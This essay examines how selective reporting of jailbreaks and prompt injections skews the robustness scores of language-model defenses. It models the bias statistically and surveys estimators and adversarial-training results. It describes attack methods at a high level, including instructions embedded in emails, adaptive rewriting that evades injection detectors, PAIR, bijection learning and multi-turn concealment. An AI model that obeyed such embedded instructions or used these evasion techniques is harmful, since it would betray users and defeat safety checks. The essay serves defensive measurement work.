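# Selection bias in reported attacks and its effect on measured robustness

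## How an attack gets reported and becomes part of a robustness score

AI developers measure a defense against misuse or hijacking by running attacks against it. These attacks come from collections of prompts that people published, sent to a company or entered in a contest. Attacks that nobody reported are missing from these collections, and they may work quite differently from the ones included. Statisticians call this problem selection bias, the error that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from the cases of interest. As a result, a defense can stop almost every attack in a collection and still let others through.

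*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2, a small detector that Meta released for screening text before a language model acts on it, on different kinds of attack. Biswas set the alarm threshold of the 86-million-parameter version so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a public dataset, and used the same threshold for every attack. The detector missed 4 of 396 standalone jailbreak prompts, many of them role-play. It missed 104 of 150 attacks in which Biswas appended instructions to emails and tables, telling any model that read them to answer in cipher, reverse its text or switch to another language. ProtectAI-v2, a detector from another company, missed 14% of the jailbreak prompts and 69% of the appended instructions.

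However, Prompt-Guard-2 also missed 53% of the attacks in the dataset that supplied the threshold, which were ordinary standalone prompts. It missed only 22% of embedded instructions about scams and misinformation. Biswas attributes these results to the detector reacting to harmful-sounding content and hardly at all to an instruction appearing where none belongs. When Biswas ran the embedded instructions against a live model, 44% of those Prompt-Guard-2 had missed succeeded, compared with 37% of those it had caught, a difference within the margin of error.

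### Basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. The attacker starts with a harmful request *h* that the model *M* would refuse, rewrites it with some transformation *T*, and receives the response *r* = *M*(*T*(*h*)). A judge, which may be a person or another model, returns true if *r* fulfills *h*. The judge uses *h* rather than *T*(*h*) because *T* may have disguised the request beyond recognition. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts the judge marks true, so a lower ASR means a more robust system.

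*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, typically by hiding an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads on the user's behalf.

An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique, such as role-play or encoding, even if their wording differs. How finely to divide attacks into families is partly a matter of taste. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven groups by mechanism, including attacks that exploit the model's output probabilities, attacks that another language model writes and refines, and attacks that spread a request over several turns.

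Guardrails and adversarial training, two common defenses, both depend on a supply of known attacks. A guardrail, such as Prompt-Guard-2, is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Nasr and colleagues examined four guardrails, three of which have public designs. Developers built each of those three by training a small language model on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attack text. Adversarial training instead trains the main model on attacks until it resists them.

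A developer can measure either defense with a static test, which uses a fixed list of previously collected attacks, or with an adaptive attack, which someone develops against that particular defense and revises after seeing how it responds. Nasr and colleagues describe the static test as common practice for language models. They add that the prompts on the lists worked against some earlier model when they were published, which may be weak evidence about the model now under test.

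### From an attacker's idea to a test set

Software security had a similar problem long before chatbots. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013), who maintained two large databases of software flaws, traced how a flaw gets into such a database, from a researcher's choice of program to the maintainers' decision to add an entry. Attacks on AI systems follow much the same path, but a developer then turns the collected attacks into training data or a test.

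The process begins when someone chooses a target. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Most did it on their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many mentioned the social credit they got for a good post. Some played informal games, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine. Presumably, fewer people tried attacks that would make a dull post or targeted systems that outsiders could not access. The study includes no one with criminal aims, because it covered people who shared their work openly.

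What these people found depended on their time and skill. Apart from the professionals, most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One participant described the group as "at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who picked up and varied each other's ideas. Such a group misses attacks that take weeks, a large computing budget or knowledge its members lack. Academic research has since added many automated methods, but these are also concentrated in a few approaches. Of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues list, 23 fall into three of their seven groups. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the effectiveness and convenience of those three approaches. They may well be right, but the count would look the same if researchers had simply kept working on what their colleagues were working on.

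Someone who finds an attack can disclose it, sell it or keep it. Many attacks go unreported without anyone deciding to hide them. Most of Inie and colleagues' participants had no organized record of their prompts or results, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots. Others withhold attacks on purpose. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher of flaws in industrial control software who stopped publishing details because keeping them private gave his new business an advantage. In the same year, the security firm IOActive (2013) argued that annual flaw statistics count only disclosures, and that markets for flaws gave more and more finders reasons not to disclose. Both examples concern conventional software, but jailbreaks create a similar incentive. Developers patch the jailbreaks they hear about, so anyone who wants to keep using one has a reason not to report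 it. The unreported attacks may therefore be among the most useful to an attacker.

A report that reaches a company has to fit the company's rules. Many companies run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope, and the scope and payments influence what people report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven vendors that exclude some attacks because they consider the result expected model behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, a private program, focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many forbidden requests. It tests them on a preset biosafety challenge, and OpenAI may grant smaller awards for partial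 successes at its discretion. These rules are reasonable ways to ration staff time, but they also filter out techniques that people have so far demonstrated only on mild examples, even if the same techniques might work for more harmful requests.

Dataset curators then choose which attacks to include. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use datasets for attacking language models. Ten of them reused existing datasets and generally kept the original categories of harm. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with them. Another sampled mostly illegal requests and included less fake news about celebrities, which he thought less severe. Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single-turn attacks, although one of the others had found that a model might refuse a bomb-making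 question asked outright but answer it after a longer conversation that concealed the purpose. These choices leave out most multi-turn attacks and any type of harm that the older datasets lack. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues sent their invitations starting from the most downloaded and most cited work, so many other people inherit these choices.

The developer applies the last filter, sometimes for purely technical reasons. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) wanted to compare several guardrails on attacks against agents, which are models that can call outside tools. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 and LlamaGuard could not represent the tool descriptions, so Fomin could not score them on those attacks. A developer who tests such a guardrail on everything it can process will report an ASR that excludes those attacks.

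### Four biases from vulnerability databases

Christey and Martin sorted the distortions in flaw statistics into four types, and each has a counterpart in jailbreak data.

They use "selection bias" more narrowly than statisticians do, to mean bias in the choice of what to study, which includes the programs a researcher examines, the methods used, and the sources a database monitors. In their best example, from August 2008, a single researcher using a rudimentary but effective method found so many symlink flaws (in which a program follows a planted file link and touches the wrong file) that he caused a marked spike in ten years of records for that type. Anyone reading only the counts could have concluded that software had suddenly become more prone to these flaws. Jailbreak collections are uneven in a similar way. In the benchmark that Fomin assembled, about a fifth of the malicious prompts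 come from two merged datasets in which people try to extract a password from a model, even after Fomin capped the larger one at 10,000 prompts.

Publication bias concerns how much of the work is published, from nothing to full technical detail. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said he did not much like work on rewriting prompts because it contributed little to technology. This is one person's opinion, but the interviewers connect it with a wider preference in machine learning for novelty and performance. If that preference is common, a crude trick that works is less likely to become a paper than an elegant algorithm with the same effect.

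Christey and Martin coined the term abstraction bias for differences in what counts as one item. One database may list ten related flaws under a single identifier while another lists them under ten, so their totals aren't comparable. Jailbreaks can likewise be counted by prompt or by technique. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) presents JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Its "tactic" label records whether a prompt uses an evasion technique but not which one, so neither the label nor the total shows how many techniques the collection contains. Users of two popular datasets, AdvBench and BeaverTails, also told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many of the harmful requests in them were rewordings of one another. When a developer computes an attack success rate over prompts, families of similar prompts with more rewordings carry more weight.

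Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and rating the attacks that were found. It can be hard to tell whether a jailbreak worked. A model may answer a question about bombs with fictional instructions that pose no danger, or begin with a refusal and then comply, and practitioners disagree about how to score such responses. Automated judges are also models, so an attack can fool them. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. These errors can raise or lower the ASR.

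### Three separate errors in a robustness score

The attack success rate (ASR) from a mixed test is the average of each attack family's success rate against the defense, weighted by that family's share of the test. The score can be inaccurate if the weights or the success rates are wrong, or if the weights change once the defense is in use.

A robustness score weights each family of attacks by its share of the test, which may differ from its share of real attacks. If role-play makes up half the test but a tenth of real attacks, it counts for half the score when it should count for a tenth. This happens even if the defense is a hand-written filter that involves no training. The size of the error depends on how much the success rates of reported families differ from those of the rest. Somebody who knew the real proportions could reweight the results, but only for families with at least a few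 examples in the test.

Training on the same mix changes the success rates themselves. A defense improves on the attack families in its training data, but perhaps not on others, and a test drawn from the same sources measures only the improvement. Fomin measured a similar effect by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the AUC reached 0.996. When he instead held out each dataset in turn from training and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912.

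This may be partly because the classifiers learned to recognize where a prompt came from. A separate classifier could name the source dataset 96.6% of the time, and most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so the source often revealed the label. The evidence is incomplete, though, because removing the 14 features that Fomin had flagged as shortcuts hardly changed the score. Withholding a dataset is also a milder test than keeping an entire attack family out of training, since the remaining datasets may contain the same technique.

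The remaining error comes from attackers moving to what the defense does not cover. Even a perfect sample of last month's attacks would mislead, because people drop techniques that stop working and take up others. Biswas imitated this with a program that rewrote injections as innocuous prose, using only the detectors' responses. The detectors' miss rate rose to nearly 100%, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked against a live model. Fomin states that withholding datasets does not measure how well a classifier withstands this kind of adaptation, because it might perform just as well on an unfamiliar dataset and still fail against someone who sets out to evade it. An adaptive attack does test this, and a success shows that a determined person can get through, but it does not measure the current mix of attacks or how many people currently get through.

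## A simple model of how selective reporting distorts the score

A small model shows how large these errors can get and what they depend on. Suppose that family *k* makes up a share *pₖ* of real attacks. Its reporting probability *sₖ* is the chance that one of its attacks ends up in the collection on which a developer trains or tests the defense, and its success rate against that defense is *aₖ*. The true ASR, *T*, is the average success rate over real attacks:

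*T* = Σ *pₖaₖ*

How much of the collection a family takes up depends on how common it is and how often people report it, so its share is proportional to *pₖsₖ*. The measured ASR, *M*, is therefore

*M* = Σ *pₖsₖaₖ* / Σ *pₖsₖ*

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two quantities should be kept separate. It treats a reported ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which the tester should define beforehand by stating what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest and what the attacker can do. It argues that studies often skip this step and go straight from a vague idea of safety to a list of numbers.

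### The covariance formula

Let E[·] stand for an average over families, weighted by their shares of real attacks. Then *T* = E[*a*] and *M* = E[*sa*] / E[*s*]. The covariance of *s* and *a*, which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, equals E[*sa*] − E[*s*]E[*a*]. Dividing it by E[*s*] gives the error in the score:

*M* − *T* = Cov(*s*, *a*) / E[*s*]

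Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who do not answer questionnaires. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations and draws three conclusions that also apply to attacks. The error disappears if reporting is uncorrelated with success, or if every family has the same reporting probability, however low. For a given covariance, the error grows as the average reporting probability falls.

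Bethlehem also works out the largest possible error for a given average response probability. The limit is 0.82 standard deviations of whatever the survey measures when 60% of the sample answers, and 8.6 for a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in. A jailbreak collection resembles the web survey, since people volunteer their attacks and nobody knows how many they kept back.

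The number of reports does not appear in the formula, so a bigger collection with the same reporting probabilities is just as biased. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes two surveys in India in 2021 that overestimated how many adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller one had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

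### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Role-play attacks make up 50% of real attacks, encoding attacks 30% and slow multi-turn attacks 20%. People report 50% of the role-play attacks, 10% of the encoding attacks and none of the multi-turn attacks. Before training, attacks in every family succeed 60% of the time.

| Family | Share of real attacks | Reporting probability | Share of collection | Success before training | Success after training |
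|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.5 | 0.5 | 89.3% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Encoding | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10.7% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Multi-turn | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before training, the measured and true ASR are both 60%. The collection is badly skewed, but this doesn't distort the score while all families work equally well. After the developer trains on the collection, the measured ASR falls to (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.20) / 0.28, or 3.9%, while the true ASR falls only to 19%. The covariance is now −0.0422, and dividing it by the average reporting probability of 0.28 gives the gap of about 15 percentage points. Biswas's tests of Prompt-Guard-2 showed that differences this wide between families are plausible.

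Training makes the covariance negative because it lowers success rates most for the families with many examples. The number of examples depends on *pₖsₖ*, so training might barely lower the success rate of a family that people always report but rarely use. How well the training carries over to other families matters more. If it lowered every family's success rate by the same number of points, the covariance would not change, and the measured improvement would be real.

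Secrecy about attacks that still work can have the same effect without any training. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) describes the equivalent problem in surveys, where the quantity being measured is one of the causes of nonresponse.

The covariance can also be positive. Papers and contests favor attacks that worked, so reported families may start out more effective than the rest. If the success rates before training had been 80% for role-play, 50% for encoding and 30% for multi-turn attacks, the measured ASR would have been 77% and the true one 61%. Testing on published attacks can therefore make an untrained system look weaker than it is. Overstated robustness is mainly a concern for defenses trained or tuned on similar attacks.

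Now suppose that attackers shift toward what still works, and the shares become 10% role-play, 20% encoding and 70% multi-turn. The true ASR rises to 46.2%, although the defense hasn't changed. The old test still gives 3.9%, and a test built from new reports would give only 7.1% if the reporting probabilities stayed the same. The developer would also receive a quarter as many reports for the same number of attacks, and might mistake the drop for an improvement.

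The example assumes a judge that never errs. Chouldechova and colleagues show that with an imperfect judge, a true success rate *α* gives an expected ASR of TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge labels as successes and FPR is the share of failures it labels as successes. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would turn the 3.9% into about 13%. This is closer to the true 19% only because two unrelated errors partly cancel.

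### Average and worst family

The true ASR is the chance that an attack drawn at random from the current mix succeeds. It is useful for estimating how much everyday abuse gets through. A determined attacker, however, will eventually settle on the family that works best, which in the example succeeds 60% of the time both before and after training. The developer cannot see this in the collection, where the most successful family is encoding, at 20%.

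The worst-family rate also depends on how finely the tester divides attacks. If every prompt counted as its own family, a single success would make the worst rate 100%. The rate is useful only when each family contains enough different attacks to show that the technique works repeatedly.

An attacker can also try several techniques on the same request. If the three families in the example failed independently, someone who tried all three would succeed 69% of the time. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measured this kind of effect with PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. The study ran it on 100 harmful requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model, using three templates (role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority) and one to three rounds of rewriting. The average success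 rate over the nine combinations was 39.7%, and the best reached 69%. With three rounds, at least one template succeeded on 88% of the requests.

The gap was wider for bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in it. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 36 variants succeeded 2.7% of the time on average and the best succeeded 17% of the time, but at least one variant worked on 43% of the requests. An attacker willing to try every variant could therefore get answers to almost half of the requests, even though the low average might reassure a developer.

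Sometimes an attacker can succeed just by repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that sampled only one response per request had reported 31% for the same requests and model. The two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some of the requests were not really harmful. Still, a success rate means little unless the tester states how many attempts the attacker gets.

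### Why reweighting cannot recover missing families

A developer who knew the reporting probabilities could correct part of the bias. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) gives the standard method, which weights each case by the overall probability of selection divided by that case's own probability of selection. In the example, each role-play report gets a weight of 0.28 / 0.5 = 0.56 and each encoding report gets 0.28 / 0.1 = 2.8. This restores the real 5:3 ratio between the two families and raises the measured ASR from 3.9% to 8.75%.

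That is still less than half the true rate. The weight for multi-turn attacks would be 0.28 / 0, which is undefined, and the collection has no multi-turn attacks to weight. The method works only if every case has some chance of selection. *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments* (Flores Cervantes, 2016) raises the same problem for surveys, where the usual model gives everybody a positive chance of responding although some people never do. Very small probabilities also cause problems. With a reporting probability of 0.001, a single report would get a weight of 280, and the result would depend heavily on whether that one attack succeeded.

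If the developer knew that unreported families made up a fifth of real attacks, the true ASR would be between 7%, if all of those attacks failed, and 27%, if all succeeded. But the developer cannot learn that share from the reports either. There are two statistical methods for estimating what a collection is missing.

### Good-Turing estimation

Suppose a developer has 200 reports, and 14 families appear in them exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report belongs to a new family is 14 / 200, or 7%. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park.

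This works because we can treat each report in turn as if it were the next to arrive. If we remove one of the 200 reports, its family is missing from the other 199 exactly when that family appears only once in the full set. This is true of 14 reports, so 14 in 200, or 7%, is a fair estimate of how often the next report will come from a family not yet seen.

The estimate is rough for a collection this small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates an earlier guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − *γ*, the error is below 1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*) for *N* independent reports. With 200 reports and 95% confidence, this bound is about 36 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from 0% to 43%. Reducing the bound to 5 points would take roughly 10,000 reports. The bound is for the worst case, and the actual error will often be much smaller.

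Good-Turing has a more basic limitation here because it predicts future reports, not future attacks. In the worked example, 200 reports would include about 179 role-play attacks and 21 encoding attacks. No family would appear only once, so the estimate would be 0%, even though a fifth of real attacks belong to a family the developer has never seen. After attackers shift, that share rises to 70%.

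The method also assumes that reports are independent. When many people copy a popular jailbreak, the copies increase the number of reports without adding new families, so the estimate is too low. Removing duplicates can make the estimate too high, because families that were reported many times may then appear only once.

A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new families a further batch of reports will contain. If the batch is *t* times the size of the existing collection, the prediction is *t* times the number of families seen once, minus *t*² times the number seen twice, plus *t*³ times the number seen three times, and so on. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), it performs well up to *t* = 1, which doubles the collection, but can become unstable beyond that. This is because the powers of *t* grow quickly and magnify chance differences in the counts.

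In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted missing-mass estimation to AI agents in ordinary use. The missing mass here is the chance of seeing a new type of failure. Developers tend to check results as they go and stop once the numbers look good, which invalidates a guarantee designed for a fixed sample size. Li and colleagues therefore built an upper bound that holds at every step simultaneously. They tested it on records of real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. In repeated simulations of 3,000 sessions drawn from these records, the bound stayed above the true missing mass throughout in 97.3% of runs, against a target of 95%. Certifying that the missing mass was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

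They also allow for testing on a different mix of tasks from the one users will bring, if the ratio between the two is known and has an upper limit. A developer can meet this condition by choosing the test tasks, but not by waiting for strangers to report attacks. The method also assumes that the missing mass can only fall as testing continues. That is reasonable if users keep bringing the same mix of tasks, but attackers can move to families that the developer has not seen, which raises the missing mass again. Li and colleagues note that if the probability of a new failure could change arbitrarily between observations, past data would give no information about the next one. Their bound also ignores how severe a failure is, so a rare but disastrous one counts the same as any other.

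### Capture-recapture

The other method compares two separate searches. Suppose one red team (people who attack a system to test it) finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all flaws, the first team's 40 flaws are about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100. The teams found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain. The Chapman formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of (41 × 31) / 13 − 1, or about 97.

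Ecologists use the method to count animals, and researchers have long applied it to software. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a code review team finds flaws but leaves them unfixed, to see whether the quality assurance team finds them again. Leaving them unfixed is essential, because if a developer patches each jailbreak as it comes in, early and late reports will overlap little and the estimate will be far too high. Repeat reports also have to be recorded, because the estimate is calculated from the overlap.

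The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose both teams look only for types of jailbreak that have had publicity. One team could still find 40 flaws and the other 30, with 12 in common, but the estimate of 100 would then cover only the publicized types. The teams' lists would be the same whether there were 50 flaws of other types or 5,000. More generally, when some flaws are easier for both teams to find, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

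The error can also go the other way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses a study that counted links in a set of documents in two ways, by label and by name. Authors tended to use one or the other, so the two methods found mostly different links, which inflated the estimate. Two red teams would have the same problem if one took role-play and the other took encoding.

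*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the idea on AI agents, using several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all the logs. In a live system that lost records when components failed, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300.

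In simulations, the method became unreliable when records went missing more often for particular kinds of action. Increasing the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the three logs could not record cut the share of intervals containing the true number to 19%. The intervals were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning. Results were also worse when Theodoro matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier. Matching is harder for red teams, who have to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks exploit the same flaw.

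Theodoro mentions an earlier use of capture-recapture to estimate how complete an LLM security audit was, which counted each of several approaches as a separate search. This is closer to red teaming, but the estimate would still leave out any flaw that none of the approaches could find. The method is therefore most useful to developers as a warning. Many flaws probably remain if two teams that worked separately found few of the same ones, but a large overlap could mean either that they found nearly everything or that they looked in the same places.

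### A bound for unforeseen attacks

The estimators so far concern what is missing from a collection. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) instead ask when robustness to the attacks used in training should carry over to attacks the developer did not foresee. They study image classifiers, where an attack is a small change to a picture that makes the model mislabel it.

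They define a threat model *N* as a rule that gives, for each input *x*, the set *N*(*x*) of altered versions an attacker can use, including *x* itself. The adversarial risk of a classifier *f* is its average loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are) when the attacker picks the worst version of every input:

*L_N*(*f*) = E[ max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of loss(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

where *y* is the correct label. Call the threat model used in training *K*, for known, and the attacker's *U*. If *U* contains nothing outside *K*, the adversary is foreseen, and the risk under *K* is at least as high as the risk under *U*. The adversary is unforeseen if *U* contains everything in *K* and more. The risk under *U* is then at least as high as under *K*, and the developer cannot tell how much higher. Because the attacker always picks the worst version, the shares and reporting probabilities of the earlier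 model play no part.

Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor *h*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top layer that turns those numbers into a label. They define the variation of *h* as the average, over inputs, of the greatest distance between the features of any two versions available to the attacker:

*V*(*h*, *N*) = E[ max over *x*₁, *x*₂ in *N*(*x*) of ‖*h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)‖ ]

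Their main result is that

*L_U*(*f*) − *L_K*(*f*) ≤ *ρσV*(*h*, *U*)

Here *ρ* limits how fast the loss can change as the classifier's output changes, and *σ* limits how fast that output can change as the features change. The worst unforeseen version of an image and any version from training both belong to *U*(*x*), so their features are at most the maximum distance apart. If the features are close and *ρ* and *σ* are not too large, the losses must be close as well.

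A developer cannot use this directly, because measuring *V*(*h*, *U*) requires knowing *U*. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function relates the two variations. This is an increasing function *e* that shrinks to zero as its input does, with *V*(*h*, *U*) ≤ *e*(*V*(*h*, *K*)) for every feature extractor *h* the model could learn. If such a function exists, making the features more stable under known attacks also tightens the limit on the damage from unknown ones.

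Whether it exists depends on how the known and unknown attacks are related. Dai and colleagues prove that it does for linear feature extractors, under a condition on their weights, when both kinds of attack are bounded changes to pixel values. They also show that it generally does not exist when training includes only unaltered images. The variation under *K* is then zero for every feature extractor, including those that an attack could easily disrupt, so it provides no information about *U*. A reporting probability of zero causes a similar problem in the simpler model. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured both variations on 315 saved versions of their models for each type of training attack, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the results. Those measurements covered only changes to pixel values.

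The theory led to a training method, variation regularization, which penalizes features that change a lot under the known attacks. Dai and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on one type of pixel change and then tested it on several attacks, including stronger pixel changes, spatial distortion and recoloring. Ordinary adversarial training gave 66.7% accuracy under the training attack, but only 0.3% when a prediction had to survive all the test attacks to count as correct. Adding the penalty raised these figures to 67.4% and 11.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. When they trained on another type of pixel change, the penalty raised accuracy against all the test attacks from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points.

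These are large relative gains, but the network still failed on almost nine images in ten. Dai and colleagues got better results by combining the penalty with an existing method that trains on any change up to a limit on how different the image looks, as estimated by another network. With a tight limit, the penalty raised accuracy against a similar list from 2.1% to 24.9%. With a looser limit, the existing method reached 27.8% on its own, and the penalty added only one point. So training on a broader range of attacks helped slightly more than the penalty, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images far more, to about 72% with the looser limit, compared with 85% with the tight limit and the penalty.

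Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and may not predict the loss under unforeseen attacks. The penalty also makes training require more computation. A developer can check for an expansion function only against attacks that somebody has already described.

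## Experiments with image classifiers: training on one attack type and testing on others

Researchers can set the reporting probabilities of attacks in an experiment, which nobody can do for real attacks. They train a classifier on one family of attacks, then test it on that family and on others held out of training. In the simple model, the training family has a reporting probability of 1 and each held-out family has a probability of 0.

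Image classifiers suit such experiments. A program can generate attacks of a chosen type, so researchers don't have to collect them. The correct label stays the same after an attack, so checking whether the attack succeeded doesn't require a fallible judge. Most studies report accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the network still labels correctly. Unlike the ASR, this measure is higher for more robust systems.

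### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The average E[·] is the adversarial risk defined earlier, where *L* is the loss and the attacker chooses a change *δ* from a permitted set *S*. The trainer looks for network weights *θ* that keep the loss low even under the most damaging change, which gives the inner maximum. In practice, the trainer attacks the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats. A network with almost no loss under this formula would resist every attack in *S*, including those nobody has invented yet, but it may not resist changes outside *S*.

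Researchers usually define *S* by a limit on the size of the change. An L∞ limit caps the largest change to any pixel value. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a picture has four gray pixels, each with value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. One attack changes them to 108, 92, 108 and 92. This change has an L∞ size of 8, an L2 size of 16 and an L1 size of 32. Another attack changes them to 116, 100, 100 and 100, a change of size 16 on all three measures. An L∞ limit of 8 permits only the first attack, an L1 limit of 16 permits only the second, and an L2 limit of 16 permits both.

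The difference is much larger for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, common limits are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.74, over three times the L2 limit. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other doesn't, so even perfect robustness to one would not guarantee robustness to the other.

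### Cheap training attacks and false robustness

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly, and early work used a shortcut. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes

*x* + *ε* · sign(∇*ₓL*)

The gradient ∇*ₓL* shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves every value by *ε* in the direction that does. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, these changes together shift the output by *εmn*, which grows with the number of inputs although the L∞ size of the change stays at *ε*. Training on FGSM examples cut a network's error on FGSM-altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this test used the same attack as the training.

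In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that testing a classifier only on the attack used to train it can be misleading. They examined a large image classifier that other researchers had trained on a one-step attack. Under that attack, it mislabeled 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary network. When they added a small random step before computing the gradient, the classifier's error rate rose to 64.8%. The new attack needed little extra computation because it still used only one gradient.

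Training had made the loss highly curved around each image, so the gradient there was a poor indicator of which changes would cause misclassification. Changes computed on this network were also less effective against undefended networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attack more than it had strengthened the network.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained the network partly on changes computed on other, fixed networks, which the network in training could not weaken. This helped against attacks prepared on one network and transferred to another. For one network design, the worst error over a set of transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. But the random-step attack, aimed directly at the network, worked about as well as before. They also describe a 2017 competition in which teams submitted attacks and defenses. The winning defense averaged 95.3% accuracy over the submitted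 attacks, but only 11.8% against some of them.

Mądry and colleagues improved the attack used in training. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in *S*, takes several small FGSM steps and moves the image back into *S* whenever it leaves. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. This suggests that PGD comes close to the worst change that gradient-based methods can find, although they acknowledge that isolated worse changes may exist. Their CIFAR-10 network labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. At the same L∞ limit, networks trained on FGSM had no resistance to PGD.

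Training on an attack that takes little compute can be enough if the attack covers more of *S*. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a network on ordinary FGSM and got 85% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 0% under PGD. When they started FGSM from a random point within the limit, accuracy under PGD rose to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%. PGD training in the same setup reached 51% but took more than five times as long.

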